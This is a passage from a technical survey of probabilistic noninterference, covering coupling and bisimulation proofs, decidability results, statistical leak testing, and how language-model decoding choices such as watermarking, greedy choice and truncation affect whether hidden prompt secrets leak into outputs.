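Hoang and colleagues found that proofs with sets, which take less work than proofs with distributions, are sometimes enough. If the hidden variables start out uniformly distributed, and the program uses only operations that keep them uniform over the remaining candidates, the shadow determines the distribution. Two programs with the same Shadow semantics then have the same probabilistic semantics. They used this result to check the dining cryptographers protocol by computer with only sets, and obtained a guarantee against attackers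 who reason with probabilities. The result does not apply to the biased bit x because x does not start out uniform.

### Random numbers that a program computes

Giving every choice a fixed probability removes the freedom that made `l := s` a legal refinement of the opening program. But an implementer still has to produce the random numbers, usually with a pseudo-random generator, which is a deterministic procedure that turns a short random seed into a long sequence of bits that looks random.

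Suppose a program encrypts a one-million-bit message by XORing it with the output of a generator with a 128-bit seed. If the generator's output were truly random, every ciphertext would be equally likely for every message. Because it isn't, the program fails even the possibilistic test, like the earlier system that encrypts a long message with a 128-bit key.

A definition that limits the observer's computing time can still accept the program. A generator is cryptographically secure if, for every test that runs in a time bounded by some fixed power of the seed length, the difference

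| P(the test accepts the generator's output) − P(the test accepts truly random bits) |

is negligible, in the sense defined earlier, as the seed gets longer.

The security of the hidden message follows from this definition. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two messages the program hides, and a fast observer guesses which one with probability 1/2 + a. The observer can be used to test the generator. Given a sequence of bits, the test picks one of the two messages by a coin toss, combines it with the sequence, shows the result to the observer, and accepts if the observer guesses correctly. If the sequence is truly random, the result is independent of the message, so the test accepts with probability 1/2. If the sequence comes from the generator, the test accepts with probability 1/2 + a. These probabilities differ by a, so by the definition a must be negligible.

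Laud (2001) defined secure information flow against an adversary with limited computing time, and pointed out that more programs then count as secure. According to Backes and Pfitzmann, that definition does not cover continuing interaction between users, an adversary and the system. Their own definition uses a policy that states which users may receive information from which others. If the policy forbids information flow from a secret user to a public one, the public user's view must not reveal which of any two behaviours the secret user followed. In the perfect case, the views must have the same distribution, as in Gray's definition. In the computational case, all users and the adversary have limited computing time, and they must be unable to tell the views apart except with negligible probability.

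Backes and Pfitzmann also prove that if an ideal system satisfies noninterference, so does any secure implementation of it. Ordinary refinement does not guarantee this. Cryptographers call a real system a secure implementation of an ideal one if every attack on the real system has a counterpart on the ideal system that looks the same to the users. Backes and Pfitzmann's example is a firewall that lets two honest users communicate and shields them from everyone else. They prove noninterference for an abstract firewall and transfer it to one that uses real cryptography.

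The guarantee depends on the seed being hard to guess. If a program seeds its generator with the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds, and a laptop can try them all. "Negligible" also describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it gives no figure for a seed of any particular length.

### Who knows the random source

A language model's server also calculates the random numbers it uses to sample tokens. Some providers want to recognise text that their model wrote, and they can do this by calculating the numbers from a secret key, which is a form of text watermarking. At each step, the server computes a number u between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding few tokens. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains u. If token A has probability 0.7 and token B has 0.3, the server picks A when u is below 0.7.

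In this example, the secret is whether a text is marked. If the numbers computed from the key look random to anyone without it, an observer who lacks the key and sees one text cannot tell whether it is marked, because every token appears with its usual probability. An observer with the key can recompute the numbers and check the token choices against them. If 40 steps of the text are each an even choice between two tokens, all 40 choices agree with the numbers in a marked text, while in an ordinary text they all agree with probability 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

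A statement of probabilistic noninterference must therefore specify whether the observer knows the random source. If the observer knows the key, the analyst has to compare output probabilities given that key, which are all 0 or 1.

An observer without the key can also learn something by sending the same prompt twice. If the server uses fresh random numbers, the two answers agree on an even choice between two tokens half the time. They always agree if it calculates the numbers from the key and the preceding tokens, so the pair has the wrong distribution even though each answer has the right one. The server can prevent this by mixing a fresh random value into the calculation, but whoever checks for the watermark must then be able to recover or guess that value.

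Knowing the random numbers can also make a secret input easier to detect. Suppose the next token has these probabilities under two secrets:

| Secret | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| s′ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The total variation distance is 0.1. But when u lies between 0.3 and 0.4, the server picks B under s and A under s′, and when u lies between 0.6 and 0.7, it picks C under s and B under s′. An observer who knows u can therefore tell the secrets apart with certainty 20% of the time, so the distance for this observer is 0.2.

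The advice from O'Neill and colleagues to use separate lists matters for the same reason. If the entries of a single list are fresh coin tosses that the public user does not know, the program that wastes one entry when x is 0 prints 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever x is. But a user who knows the list can work out x from the output. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an implementation with a pseudo-random generator should use one stream of numbers for secret choices and another for public ones.

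### Greedy choice instead of sampling

Replacing sampling with greedy choice also fixes a random choice. Every text that greedy choice can produce is also possible under plain sampling, so the change satisfies a specification that lists only the possible outputs. Whether it can leak a secret depends on whether the distributions under different secrets are exactly equal.

Suppose that, after every possible text so far, a model gives exactly the same next-token distribution under secrets s and s′, and that the decoding rule depends only on that distribution, the public text so far, and fresh random numbers. Then the first token has the same probabilities under both secrets, and so does each later token given the text before it. Every complete text therefore has the same probability under both secrets. This holds for plain sampling at any temperature, truncated sampling and greedy decoding.

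"Pick a highest-scoring token" leaves an open choice when two tokens tie for the top score. If A and B both have probability 0.5 under both secrets, the server may pick whichever token its processor handles first, and that order may depend on the secret. If it does, the output reveals the secret, as in `l := s`. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as picking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, prevents this leak.

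Near equality gives no such protection. Suppose a model has only two possible tokens:

| Secret | A | B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.501 | 0.499 | A |
| s′ | 0.499 | 0.501 | B |

Under sampling, the total variation distance is 0.002, so an observer who sees one token can guess the secret correctly with probability 0.501 if the two secrets are equally likely. Under greedy choice, the distance is 1 and one token reveals the secret. An observer would need about a million independent samples to do nearly as well under sampling. With that many samples, A appears on average 501,000 times under s and 499,000 times under s′, and an observer who guesses the secret from the more frequent token is wrong about 2% of the time.

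Greedy choice is safe if the leading token is ahead by more than 2d, where d is the distance between the distributions under the two secrets. The probability of any token differs by at most d between them, so the same token leads under both. The example fails this check because the lead is 0.002 and 2d is 0.004. The check must succeed at every step of the text, for every pair of secrets.

Fixing a random choice can also remove a leak. Suppose the model gives A and B the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under s, and 0.6 and 0.4 under s′. Greedy choice picks A under both secrets, so the token reveals nothing. Under sampling the distance is 0.3, and repeated queries make the secrets easier to distinguish. In 20 independent samples, B appears twice on average under s and eight times under s′. An observer who guesses s′ when B appears at least five times is wrong about 4% of the time under s and 5% under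 s′.

Lowering the temperature moves gradually from sampling towards greedy choice. It increases the distance in one example and reduces it in the other:

| Temperature | Distance, 0.501/0.499 against 0.499/0.501 | Distance, 0.9/0.1 against 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.197 | below 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.964 | below 0.001 |
| greedy choice | 1 | 0 |

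A leak measured at one temperature therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the leak at another. In the second example, greedy choice can still leak information if there are more secrets. For example, a third secret might give A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.55. Under sampling, its distance from s′ is only 0.15, but greedy choice picks B for it, which distinguishes it with certainty from both s and s′.

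## Proving or testing that two output distributions are equal

A single run never shows whether a program satisfies noninterference. If a program prints 1, it may print 1 for every secret, or it may print the secret, which happens to be 1. Noninterference is therefore what Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty, a requirement on a whole set of runs.

Two runs with the same public input and different outputs are enough to refute deterministic noninterference. They do not prove that a randomized program leaks, because it may be able to produce both outputs under both secrets. Refuting possibilistic noninterference requires showing that an output possible with one secret can never occur with another, and no finite number of runs can show that. Probabilistic noninterference depends on exact probabilities, which a finite number of runs can only estimate. Certainty about either property therefore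 requires analyzing the program's text or a complete model of its states.

### Pairing the random choices of two runs

One proof method, coupling, takes two runs with different secrets and pairs up their random choices so that the public outputs always match. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Probabilistic computations*, a set of lecture slides, demonstrate it on the one-time pad. In the smallest case, the program tosses a fair coin x that nobody else sees and prints x xor y, where y is a secret bit. Pair each coin x in a run with y = 0 with the opposite coin, 1 − x, in a run with y = 1:

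| Coin when y = 0 | Output | Paired coin when y = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Inverting a fair coin flip gives another fair coin flip, so pairing the runs this way leaves each run's own distribution unchanged. The paired runs always print the same bit, so every output has the same probability under both secrets.

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs whose first component, taken alone, follows the first distribution and whose second component, taken alone, follows the second. For two n-bit messages m and m′, the proof pairs the key k in the first run with the key m xor k xor m′ in the second. The second output is then m′ xor (m xor k xor m′), which equals m xor k, the first output.

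The pairing exists only in the proof, and real runs toss independent coins. The paired runs must agree on everything the observer sees. If the program also printed x, the paired runs would print different values of x and the proof would fail. It should fail, because an observer who knows x can compute y.

When two output distributions are equal, a coupling with matching outputs always exists, since one can draw a single output and assign it to both runs. The hard part is pairing the program's own random choices so that the outputs match. A coupling whose outputs sometimes differ is still useful, because the total variation distance is at most the probability that they differ. For the best coupling, the two are equal.

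A server that uses the same random number u under two secrets couples the two runs imperfectly. In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C had probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 under s, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under s′. The tokens differed 20% of the time, although the distance between the distributions is 0.1. A better coupling picks A, B or C for both runs with probability 0.3 each. Otherwise, it picks C under s and A under s′, so the tokens differ only 10% of the time.

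Gaboardi and Stoughton's slides also cover programs that may never finish. They assign to each program and starting memory a subdistribution over final memories, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the program runs forever. Suppose a program sets l to 1 if a secret bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, it first tosses a fair coin and loops forever on heads, and otherwise sets l to 1. The program finishes with l = 1 with probability 1 when the bit is 0 and 1/2 when the bit is 1. Comparing the subdistributions therefore reveals a leak that the 1996 definition does not cover.

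### Grouping states into classes

Probabilistic bisimulation, like Smith's weak version for threads, sorts a program's states into classes that look alike to the observer. The strict form also counts steps that stay within a class. For any two states q and q′ in one class and every class C, it requires the same total probability of moving into C in one step:

Σ P(q, t) = Σ P(q′, t), where both sums run over the states t in C.

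Take a program with a secret bit h:

```
if h = 0
  then toss a fair coin; print 0 on heads and 1 on tails
  else draw n from 1, 2, 3, 4 with equal probability;
       print 0 if n is 1 or 2, and 1 otherwise
```

The states fall into four classes: the two states in which the program is about to make its random choice, all states about to print 0, all states about to print 1, and the finished states. The coin leads to the second class with probability 1/2, and the draw leads there with probability 1/4 + 1/4, so the condition holds for that class. It also holds for the other classes, so the outputs have the same distribution for both values of h. The check looks only one step ahead from each state, yet it covers runs of any length.

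The method can reject secure programs. For example, it rejects the earlier program that prints 0 and then 1 or 2, even if fair coin tosses make the output distributions equal, because after the 0 one run has yet to choose between 1 and 2 and the other has already chosen. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi, 2015) uses a form of bisimulation that relates distributions over states instead of single states. This form matches the state where the choice is still open with the distribution that gives probability 1/2 to having chosen 1 and 1/2 to having chosen 2.

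*Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and Bernardo, 2025) applies bisimulation to process calculi, small formal languages for interacting systems. In its model, some states allow a nondeterministic choice among actions, and others a probabilistic choice. The test for noninterference compares two versions of a system, one with secret actions blocked and one with them hidden, meaning turned into silent steps. If the two are equivalent, a public observer cannot tell whether secret users did anything.

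Whether two systems are equivalent depends on the definition of equivalence. Consider a system that can do b, or take a silent step after which it can only do a. A second system has the same options and can also do a immediately. The two are weakly bisimilar, because the first system can match a by taking the silent step and then doing a. They are not branching bisimilar, because the silent step removes the option b.

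This matters for reversible systems, which can undo their steps. If the first system undoes only its a, it returns to a state without b, whereas the second returns to a state with b if it undoes its immediate a. Esposito and colleagues prove that in their probabilistic model, branching bisimilarity coincides with a weak bisimilarity that must also match undone steps. They therefore use the weak version for irreversible systems and the branching version for reversible ones. An earlier probabilistic calculus attached probabilities to operators such as parallel composition, so its security properties had to hold for every value of those parameters. Esposito and colleagues avoid that condition by attaching probabilities only to probabilistic choices.

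### Typing rules and machine-checked proofs

Typing rules need only a mechanical check of a program's text, whereas coupling and bisimulation need a new idea for each program. *Formalizing Probabilistic Noninterference* (Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow) derives typing rules for multithreaded programs that run under a uniform scheduler and may toss coins. A command is discreet if it never changes public data. A command is self-isomorphic if, from any two memories that agree on public data, it takes the same branches with the same probabilities and has the same effect on public data. One of the rules accepts a sequence of two commands if the first is self-isomorphic and the second is secure, or if the first is secure and the second is discreet.

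For example, with h secret and l public:

```
l := 0 or l := 1, each with probability 1/2
if h = 0 then h := 1 else h := 2
```

The first command, the coin toss, does not depend on h, so it is self-isomorphic. The second, the branch on h, changes only h, so it is discreet, and the rule accepts the program. If the commands are swapped, the rule rejects the program because the branch on h is not self-isomorphic and the coin toss is not discreet. However, l has the same distribution in either order.

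The rules are strict because other threads may be running. Popescu and colleagues give this pair:

```
thread 1:   (if h = 0 then (h := 1; h := 2) else h := 3);   l := 4
thread 2:   l := 5
```

Thread 1 always leaves l at 4 when run alone, but the rules reject it, and it leaks when run with thread 2. Counting the test as a step, thread 1 takes four steps if h is 0 and three otherwise. The final value of l is 5 only if the scheduler runs all of these steps before thread 2's single step, which has probability 1/16 if h is 0 and 1/8 otherwise. Popescu and colleagues give the probability that l ends as 4 as 1/4 and 1/8, but the step-by-step semantics in the same paper gives 15/16 and 7/8. The probability depends on h in both sets of figures, so the leak exists either way.

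Typing rules also reject the program that prints x xor y, because its output expression contains the secret y. Proving that the program is safe requires an argument about the distribution of x, such as the coupling above.

Popescu and colleagues checked their results in the proof assistant Isabelle, in about 8000 lines. They distinguish two guarantees. Any-moment security requires the public data to have the same distribution for all secrets after any given number of steps. End security requires this only of the final public data. Strong bisimilarity, which matches each step of one run with a step of the other, implies any-moment security, which implies end security. A weaker bisimilarity, which lets one run pause while the other takes a step with no public effect, implies end security if the program finishes with probability 1.

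A program can finish with probability 1 even though no fixed number of steps guarantees that it will. One example is a program that repeatedly adds 1 to h or subtracts 1 from it, each with probability 1/2, until h reaches 0. Popescu and colleagues' theorem covers such programs, whereas an earlier version of end security applied only to programs that finish on every run.

The typing rules that follow from these results are equivalent to those that Smith and others had justified by hand. The proofs assume a uniform scheduler and do not cover threads that create other threads. *Probabilistic Noninterference* (Popescu and Hölzl, 2014) contains them and is available in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. Isabelle has checked a theorem about a model language, so the theorem does not cover a compiler or processor that changes the timing of steps.

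### What an algorithm can decide

If a system has finitely many states and makes only probabilistic choices, an algorithm can decide whether two output distributions are exactly equal. The usual model is a labelled Markov chain, which at each step picks a transition from its current state with fixed probabilities, emits the transition's letter and moves to the next state. Two secrets correspond to two starting states, and the algorithm checks whether every string of letters has the same probability from both.

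*On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) shows that it is enough to compare strings whose length is twice the number of states. Checking them one by one would take exponential time, but linear algebra avoids this. Each string has a row of numbers, which are the probabilities of emitting it from each state. The algorithm starts with the empty string, puts each letter in front of the strings kept so far, and keeps a new string and its row only if the row is not a linear combination of the rows already kept. There can be no more independent rows than there are states, so the algorithm soon stops.

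The program that prints 0 and then 1 or 2 shows how this works. Start state A prints 0 and leaves the choice between 1 and 2 until later, while start state B prints 0 and makes the choice in the same step. In state U the choice has not yet been made. State C1 prints 1, state C2 prints 2, and the end state prints full stops forever.

| String | A | B | U | C1 | C2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
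| empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every other row is a combination of these four. The row for the string 01, for example, has 1/2 under A and B and 0 elsewhere, which is half the row for 0. Since A and B have equal entries in these four rows, they have equal entries in every row, so the two distributions are the same. The method succeeds here even though state-by-state bisimulation fails.

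The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but a program with a single 64-bit variable can have 2⁶⁴ states.

Deciding how far apart two distributions are is much harder than deciding whether they are equal. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every finite chain that emits finite strings, whether the distance between the string distributions produced from two starting distributions is greater than a given threshold. The proof is a reduction from the question of whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability greater than 1/2, which is known to be undecidable. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can decide if the distance is at least the threshold.

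An algorithm can nevertheless approximate the distance arbitrarily closely. If the distance exceeds the threshold, a close enough approximation is enough to establish this. If the distance equals the threshold, the question stays open however close the approximation is. Kiefer shows that the approximation can be done with a polynomial amount of memory but is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. It is #P-hard even for chains without loops, which always stop after a bounded number of steps.

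Replacing exact equality with a tolerance makes the requirement easier to meet but harder to check. The exception is a total variation distance of exactly 1, which Chen and Kiefer show how to detect in polynomial time for chains that emit infinite strings. At that distance, an observer of the whole output can identify the starting state with probability 1. Distances between 0 and 1 can be irrational even when every probability in the chain is rational, and in one of their examples the distance is √2/4.

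Systems that mix open and random choices are harder still to compare. Fijalkow and colleagues ask whether, for every strategy that settles one system's open choices, a second system has a strategy that gives the same distribution over output strings. They prove that no algorithm decides this in general, even if the first system has no open choices. If the second system has none, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. A program that branches on a secret can run an arbitrary system in each branch, so noninterference defined by matching strategies in this way is also undecidable in general.

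Other definitions require equal probabilities under each single scheduler. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends the logic HyperPCTL to express this requirement. One of its formulas requires that, under every scheduler, any two starting states have the same probability of reaching a given public result. In the paper's example, an observer of the public variable l can learn whether a secret h is above zero if the scheduler always picks action α, but learns nothing if it always picks the other action, β. The system therefore violates a formula that requires equality under all schedulers but satisfies one that requires it under at least one.

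Ábrahám and colleagues prove that checking HyperPCTL formulas is undecidable if schedulers may toss coins and remember the past. It becomes decidable if a scheduler must always make the same choice in the same state. For formulas about one such scheduler, the problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete in the size of the system, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. The restriction also excludes real schedulers such as round-robin, which depends on whose turn came last.

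Schedulers without memory cannot produce some probabilities that schedulers with memory can. Suppose a state offers two actions, one leading to a goal and the other returning to the same state. A scheduler without memory reaches the goal with probability 1 or 0, because if it has any positive chance of taking the first action at each visit, it eventually takes it with probability 1. A scheduler with memory can reach the goal with probability 1/2 by tossing a fair coin once and remembering that it has done so. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a similar undecidability result for another logic. It also gives one procedure that can prove some formulas and another that looks for counterexamples among schedulers with limited memory.

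| System | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finite Markov chain | Are the distributions equal? | polynomial time |
| Finite Markov chain, infinite output | Is the distance exactly 1? | polynomial time |
| Finite Markov chain, finite output | Is the distance above a threshold? | undecidable |
| Open and random choices | Can the second system match every strategy of the first? | undecidable |
| Open and random choices | Does a HyperPCTL formula hold for all kinds of scheduler? | undecidable |
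| Open and random choices | Does it hold for schedulers without memory or coins? | decidable |

### How many runs a test needs

Often the analyst has no model of the system and can only run it. The easiest case is one in which both candidate distributions are known. In the countdown program under a fair-coin scheduler, l ends as 2 with probability 3/4 if h is 0 and 15/16 if h is 1. The midpoint is 27/32, which is 3/32 from each. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that an observed frequency in n independent runs misses the true probability by at least t in a given direction:

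P(error) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With t = 3/32, the right side falls to 0.01 at n = ln(100)/(2t²) ≈ 261.98, so 262 runs are enough. The observer guesses h = 0 if l ends as 2 in at most 221 of them and h = 1 otherwise, and is wrong at most 1% of the time for either value of h. The bound is conservative because it holds for any probabilities. The earlier exact calculation for this program gave an error below 0.5% with 100 runs.

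The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. For a gap of 0.002, such as that between token probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the same bound requires about 2.3 million runs.

Testing is harder if both distributions are unknown and there are many possible outputs. Suppose N outputs are possible, and the analyst wants to distinguish equal distributions from distributions at least a distance e apart. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that the number of samples needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

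N^(2/3) / e^(4/3) and N^(1/2) / e².

The number of samples needed depends on N because the analyst has to see repeated outputs. Suppose that under s the output is uniform over N strings, and under s′ it is uniform over half of them, but the analyst does not know which half. The distance is 1/2. Until some string appears twice, the analyst has only a list of different strings, which either secret would produce. Repeats become likely only after roughly √N samples, as in the birthday problem. The exponent 2/3 comes from harder cases, in which a few common outputs repeat so often that random variation in their counts hides the repeats among the rare ones.

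For a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 and a distance of 0.1, the first expression is about 29,000 samples, which is feasible. For texts of 100 tokens, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰ and the first expression exceeds 10³¹³ samples, which is impossible to collect.

These are worst-case figures, and real distributions may be easier to test because a model gives most strings almost no probability. An analyst can reduce N by grouping outputs, for instance by their first token or by whether they contain a certain word. Grouping never increases the distance between two distributions, so if the grouped distributions differ, the original ones do too. But equal grouped distributions prove little about the originals, since the secret may affect something that the grouping ignores.

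Samples can give strong evidence that two output distributions differ, but they can never establish that the distributions are exactly equal. Suppose a program prints its secret once in a million runs and otherwise behaves the same for every secret. A test with 262 runs misses the leak with probability 0.9997. If an output never appears in n runs, its probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a million runs without a leak are still consistent with a leak once in about 330,000 runs. A test also covers only the secrets it tries, and testing many pairs of secrets produces false alarms by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 pairs with equal output distributions produce about five false alarms on average.

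### Comparing two language-model services

Researchers have used such tests on commercial language models, where the hidden variable is how the provider runs the model. A company serving a model with published weights may round the weights to save memory, add a watermark or train the model further without telling its customers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test for such changes by comparing samples from the service with samples from a reference copy of the model.

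They avoid estimating the probability of each text by using a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two texts are. The maximum mean discrepancy compares similarity within each distribution with similarity between them. If X and X′ are independent texts from the first distribution, and Y and Y′ from the second, its square is

E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)],

where E is the average over random draws. Let the texts be single tokens, and let k be 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Token A has probability 0.9 in one distribution and 0.6 in the other, with B taking the rest. The three averages are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.58, so the result is 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. Equal distributions always give 0. With samples, the estimate varies around the true value, so the test reports a difference only if the estimate is larger than chance would explain.

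With a simple string kernel and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against a range of altered models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 had a different output distribution from Meta's published weights.

The same design can test for noninterference if two prompts, one containing secret s and the other secret s′, replace the two services. The kernel k determines which leaks the test can find. Suppose k counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, and the model writes AA or BB with equal probability under s, and AB or BA with equal probability under s′. Two independent texts then agree in one position on average, whichever secrets they come from, so the discrepancy is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. However, the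 total variation distance is 1, and an observer can learn the secret from a single answer by checking whether its two tokens are equal.

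## Which definition fits a language model's output

Testing or proving noninterference for a language model requires choosing a definition first. Suppose a company puts hidden instructions containing a secret s in front of every customer's question. The question is the public input p, and the customer sees only the text of the answer. The model computes its token probabilities from the whole prompt, including s, and the server draws each token at random. Under plain sampling, every such system satisfies possibilistic noninterference, however badly it leaks, and almost none satisfies exact probabilistic noninterference. A usable definition therefore has to tolerate some difference between the output distributions for different secrets, and how much it can safely tolerate depends on what the observer can see.

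### Every text is possible after every prompt

The argument that plain sampling always passes the possibilistic test has four premises:

1. After any prompt and any text so far, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a finite score.
2. The softmax turns a finite score into a probability above zero, because an exponential is never zero.
3. Plain sampling picks each token with exactly that probability.
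4. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

So for every p and s, Out(p, s) is the set of all texts within the length limit. This set is the same for any two secrets, so possibilistic noninterference holds. The argument doesn't depend on the prompt's contents or the model's training, so it applies equally to a model that ignores its hidden instructions and to one that recites them to 9,999 customers out of 10,000.

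Most texts in this set will never appear. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, yet the test counts it the same as the most likely answer.

Some real servers break the premises by setting the scores of banned tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. If the banned tokens are the same for every secret, the sets of possible outputs stay equal. But the sets differ if a company tries to protect a secret word by banning it. When the secret is "apple", no answer contains "apple", though answers can contain it when the secret is "river". A customer who keeps asking for lists of common fruits can then learn the secret by noticing that "apple" is always missing.

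Rounding also produces zero probabilities. In the usual 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a server that computes probabilities in this format assigns zero to any token whose score is more than about 17 below the leading one. In the 32-bit format, the gap has to be about 104. The secret can affect which tokens are rounded to zero, so whether a system satisfies strict possibilistic noninterference can depend on the number format, even though each of these tokens has a probability below one in ten million before rounding.

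### Truncated sampling

Suppose the hidden instructions contain one secret bit. The model answers a certain question "yes" with probability 0.9 if the bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0, and otherwise answers "no". Both supports are {yes, no}, so the model passes the possibilistic test. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. If the two values of the bit are equally likely beforehand, an observer can guess the bit correctly from one answer with probability 0.9.

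*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives a general form of truncation that assigns probability 0 to every token outside the kept set, so truncation can change the supports. Under top-p sampling with a limit of 0.8, "yes" alone reaches the limit when the bit is 1, and "no" alone reaches it when the bit is 0. The supports become {yes} and {no}, the distance rises to 1, and the model fails the test.

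The possibilistic test gives the right result here, but under truncation its results do not track the size of the leak. With a limit of 0.95, top-p sampling keeps both tokens, so the model passes even though the distance is still 0.8. Now suppose token A has probability 0.801 under s and 0.799 under s′, and token B has the rest. Without truncation, the output reveals almost nothing about the secret. With a limit of 0.8, however, top-p sampling keeps only A under s but both tokens under s′, so the model fails, because an observer who sees B knows that the secret is s′.

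| Probability of the leading token under s and s′ | Decoding rule | Equal supports? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | plain sampling | yes | 0.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | top-p, limit 0.95 | yes | 0.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | top-p, limit 0.8 | no | 1 |
| 0.801 and 0.799 | plain sampling | yes | 0.002 |
| 0.801 and 0.799 | top-p, limit 0.8 | no | 0.201 |

In a long answer, truncation gives an observer many chances to rule out a candidate secret. Suppose the observer has a copy of the model and knows everything in the prompt except the secret. For each candidate, they can recompute the set of tokens that truncation keeps at each step and check whether it contains the token that appeared. One token outside the set rules the candidate out for certain. If each token has a 1% chance of falling outside a wrong candidate's set, that candidate remains possible after a 500-token answer with probability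 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

### Counting only the likely outputs

One defense of the possibilistic test is that it goes wrong only because it counts very improbable texts. The test could instead count only outputs with probability at least t, much as Halpern and O'Neill suggest separating likely possibilities from very unlikely ones. With t = 0.2, the sets in the yes/no example are {yes} and {no}, so the model correctly fails the test even under plain sampling.

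A probability threshold t does not work for whole texts, because almost every long text is improbable. If each token has probability 0.5, a text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For any ordinary t, no long text is probable enough to count under either secret, so both sets are empty and the model passes.

One can instead apply the threshold to each next token, after every possible text so far. But the verdict then depends on where the probabilities lie relative to t. With t = 0.2 and only two tokens, if one has probability 0.7 under s and 0.3 under s′, both tokens count under s and s′, and the model passes with a distance of 0.4. A token with probability 0.201 under s and 0.199 under s′ makes the model fail.

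*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) calls truncation by a threshold "an inherently limited approach" to improving text, because if a model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, no threshold removes only the bad one. Thresholds are similarly limited as a test for leaks, because a token's probability does not determine how much it reveals. A token with probability 0.3 under both secrets, s and s′, reveals nothing by itself. A token with probability 0.01 under s and 0.0001 under s′ multiplies the odds in favour of s by 100, but any threshold above 0.01 excludes it.

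The natural repair is to require equal sets at every threshold t. An output's probability is the largest t at which the set still contains it, so if the sets agree at every t, the probabilities agree too. The repaired test is therefore probabilistic noninterference.

### Exact equality and the states inside the model

Exact equality is hard to satisfy for a model that processes the secret at all. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so two prompts give the same next-token probabilities exactly when their scores differ by one constant across the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 49,999 equations, which must hold after every possible continuation of the prompts. Training adjusts a model to use its prompt, so there is no reason to expect these equations to hold.

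Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers. In an experiment in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), adding "why" to a request for a 20-word answer could change the distribution of responses, though not equally in all conditions. The added word is an instruction, which the model should follow. A secret unrelated to the question may have a much smaller effect, but exact equality of the output distributions requires that it have none.

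A theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) comes close to ruling this out. It concerns the last-token state, the list of numbers that a model computes at the final position of its prompt and uses to predict the next token. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length K, and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The initial parameters must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability 1 over the initial draw, any two different prompts of at most K tokens have different last-token states.

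The proof considers the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give the two prompts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere, and randomly initialized parameters also give them different states with probability 1. They then show that gradient steps cannot move the distribution of parameters onto a set with no volume. Since there are finitely many prompts of at most K tokens, the result holds for all pairs at once.

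They also looked for collisions in real models. Among the last-token states of 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs), they found no two closer than 10⁻⁶. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits showed no collisions either.

So a prompt that contains s and one that contains s′ almost surely produce different states, which is a strong reason to expect different probabilities. The theorem does not cover the step from states to probabilities. The model multiplies the state by a matrix to get a score for each token, and the two prompts would give the same probabilities only if every token's score differed by the same amount between them. With a matrix that has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, this would happen only by coincidence.

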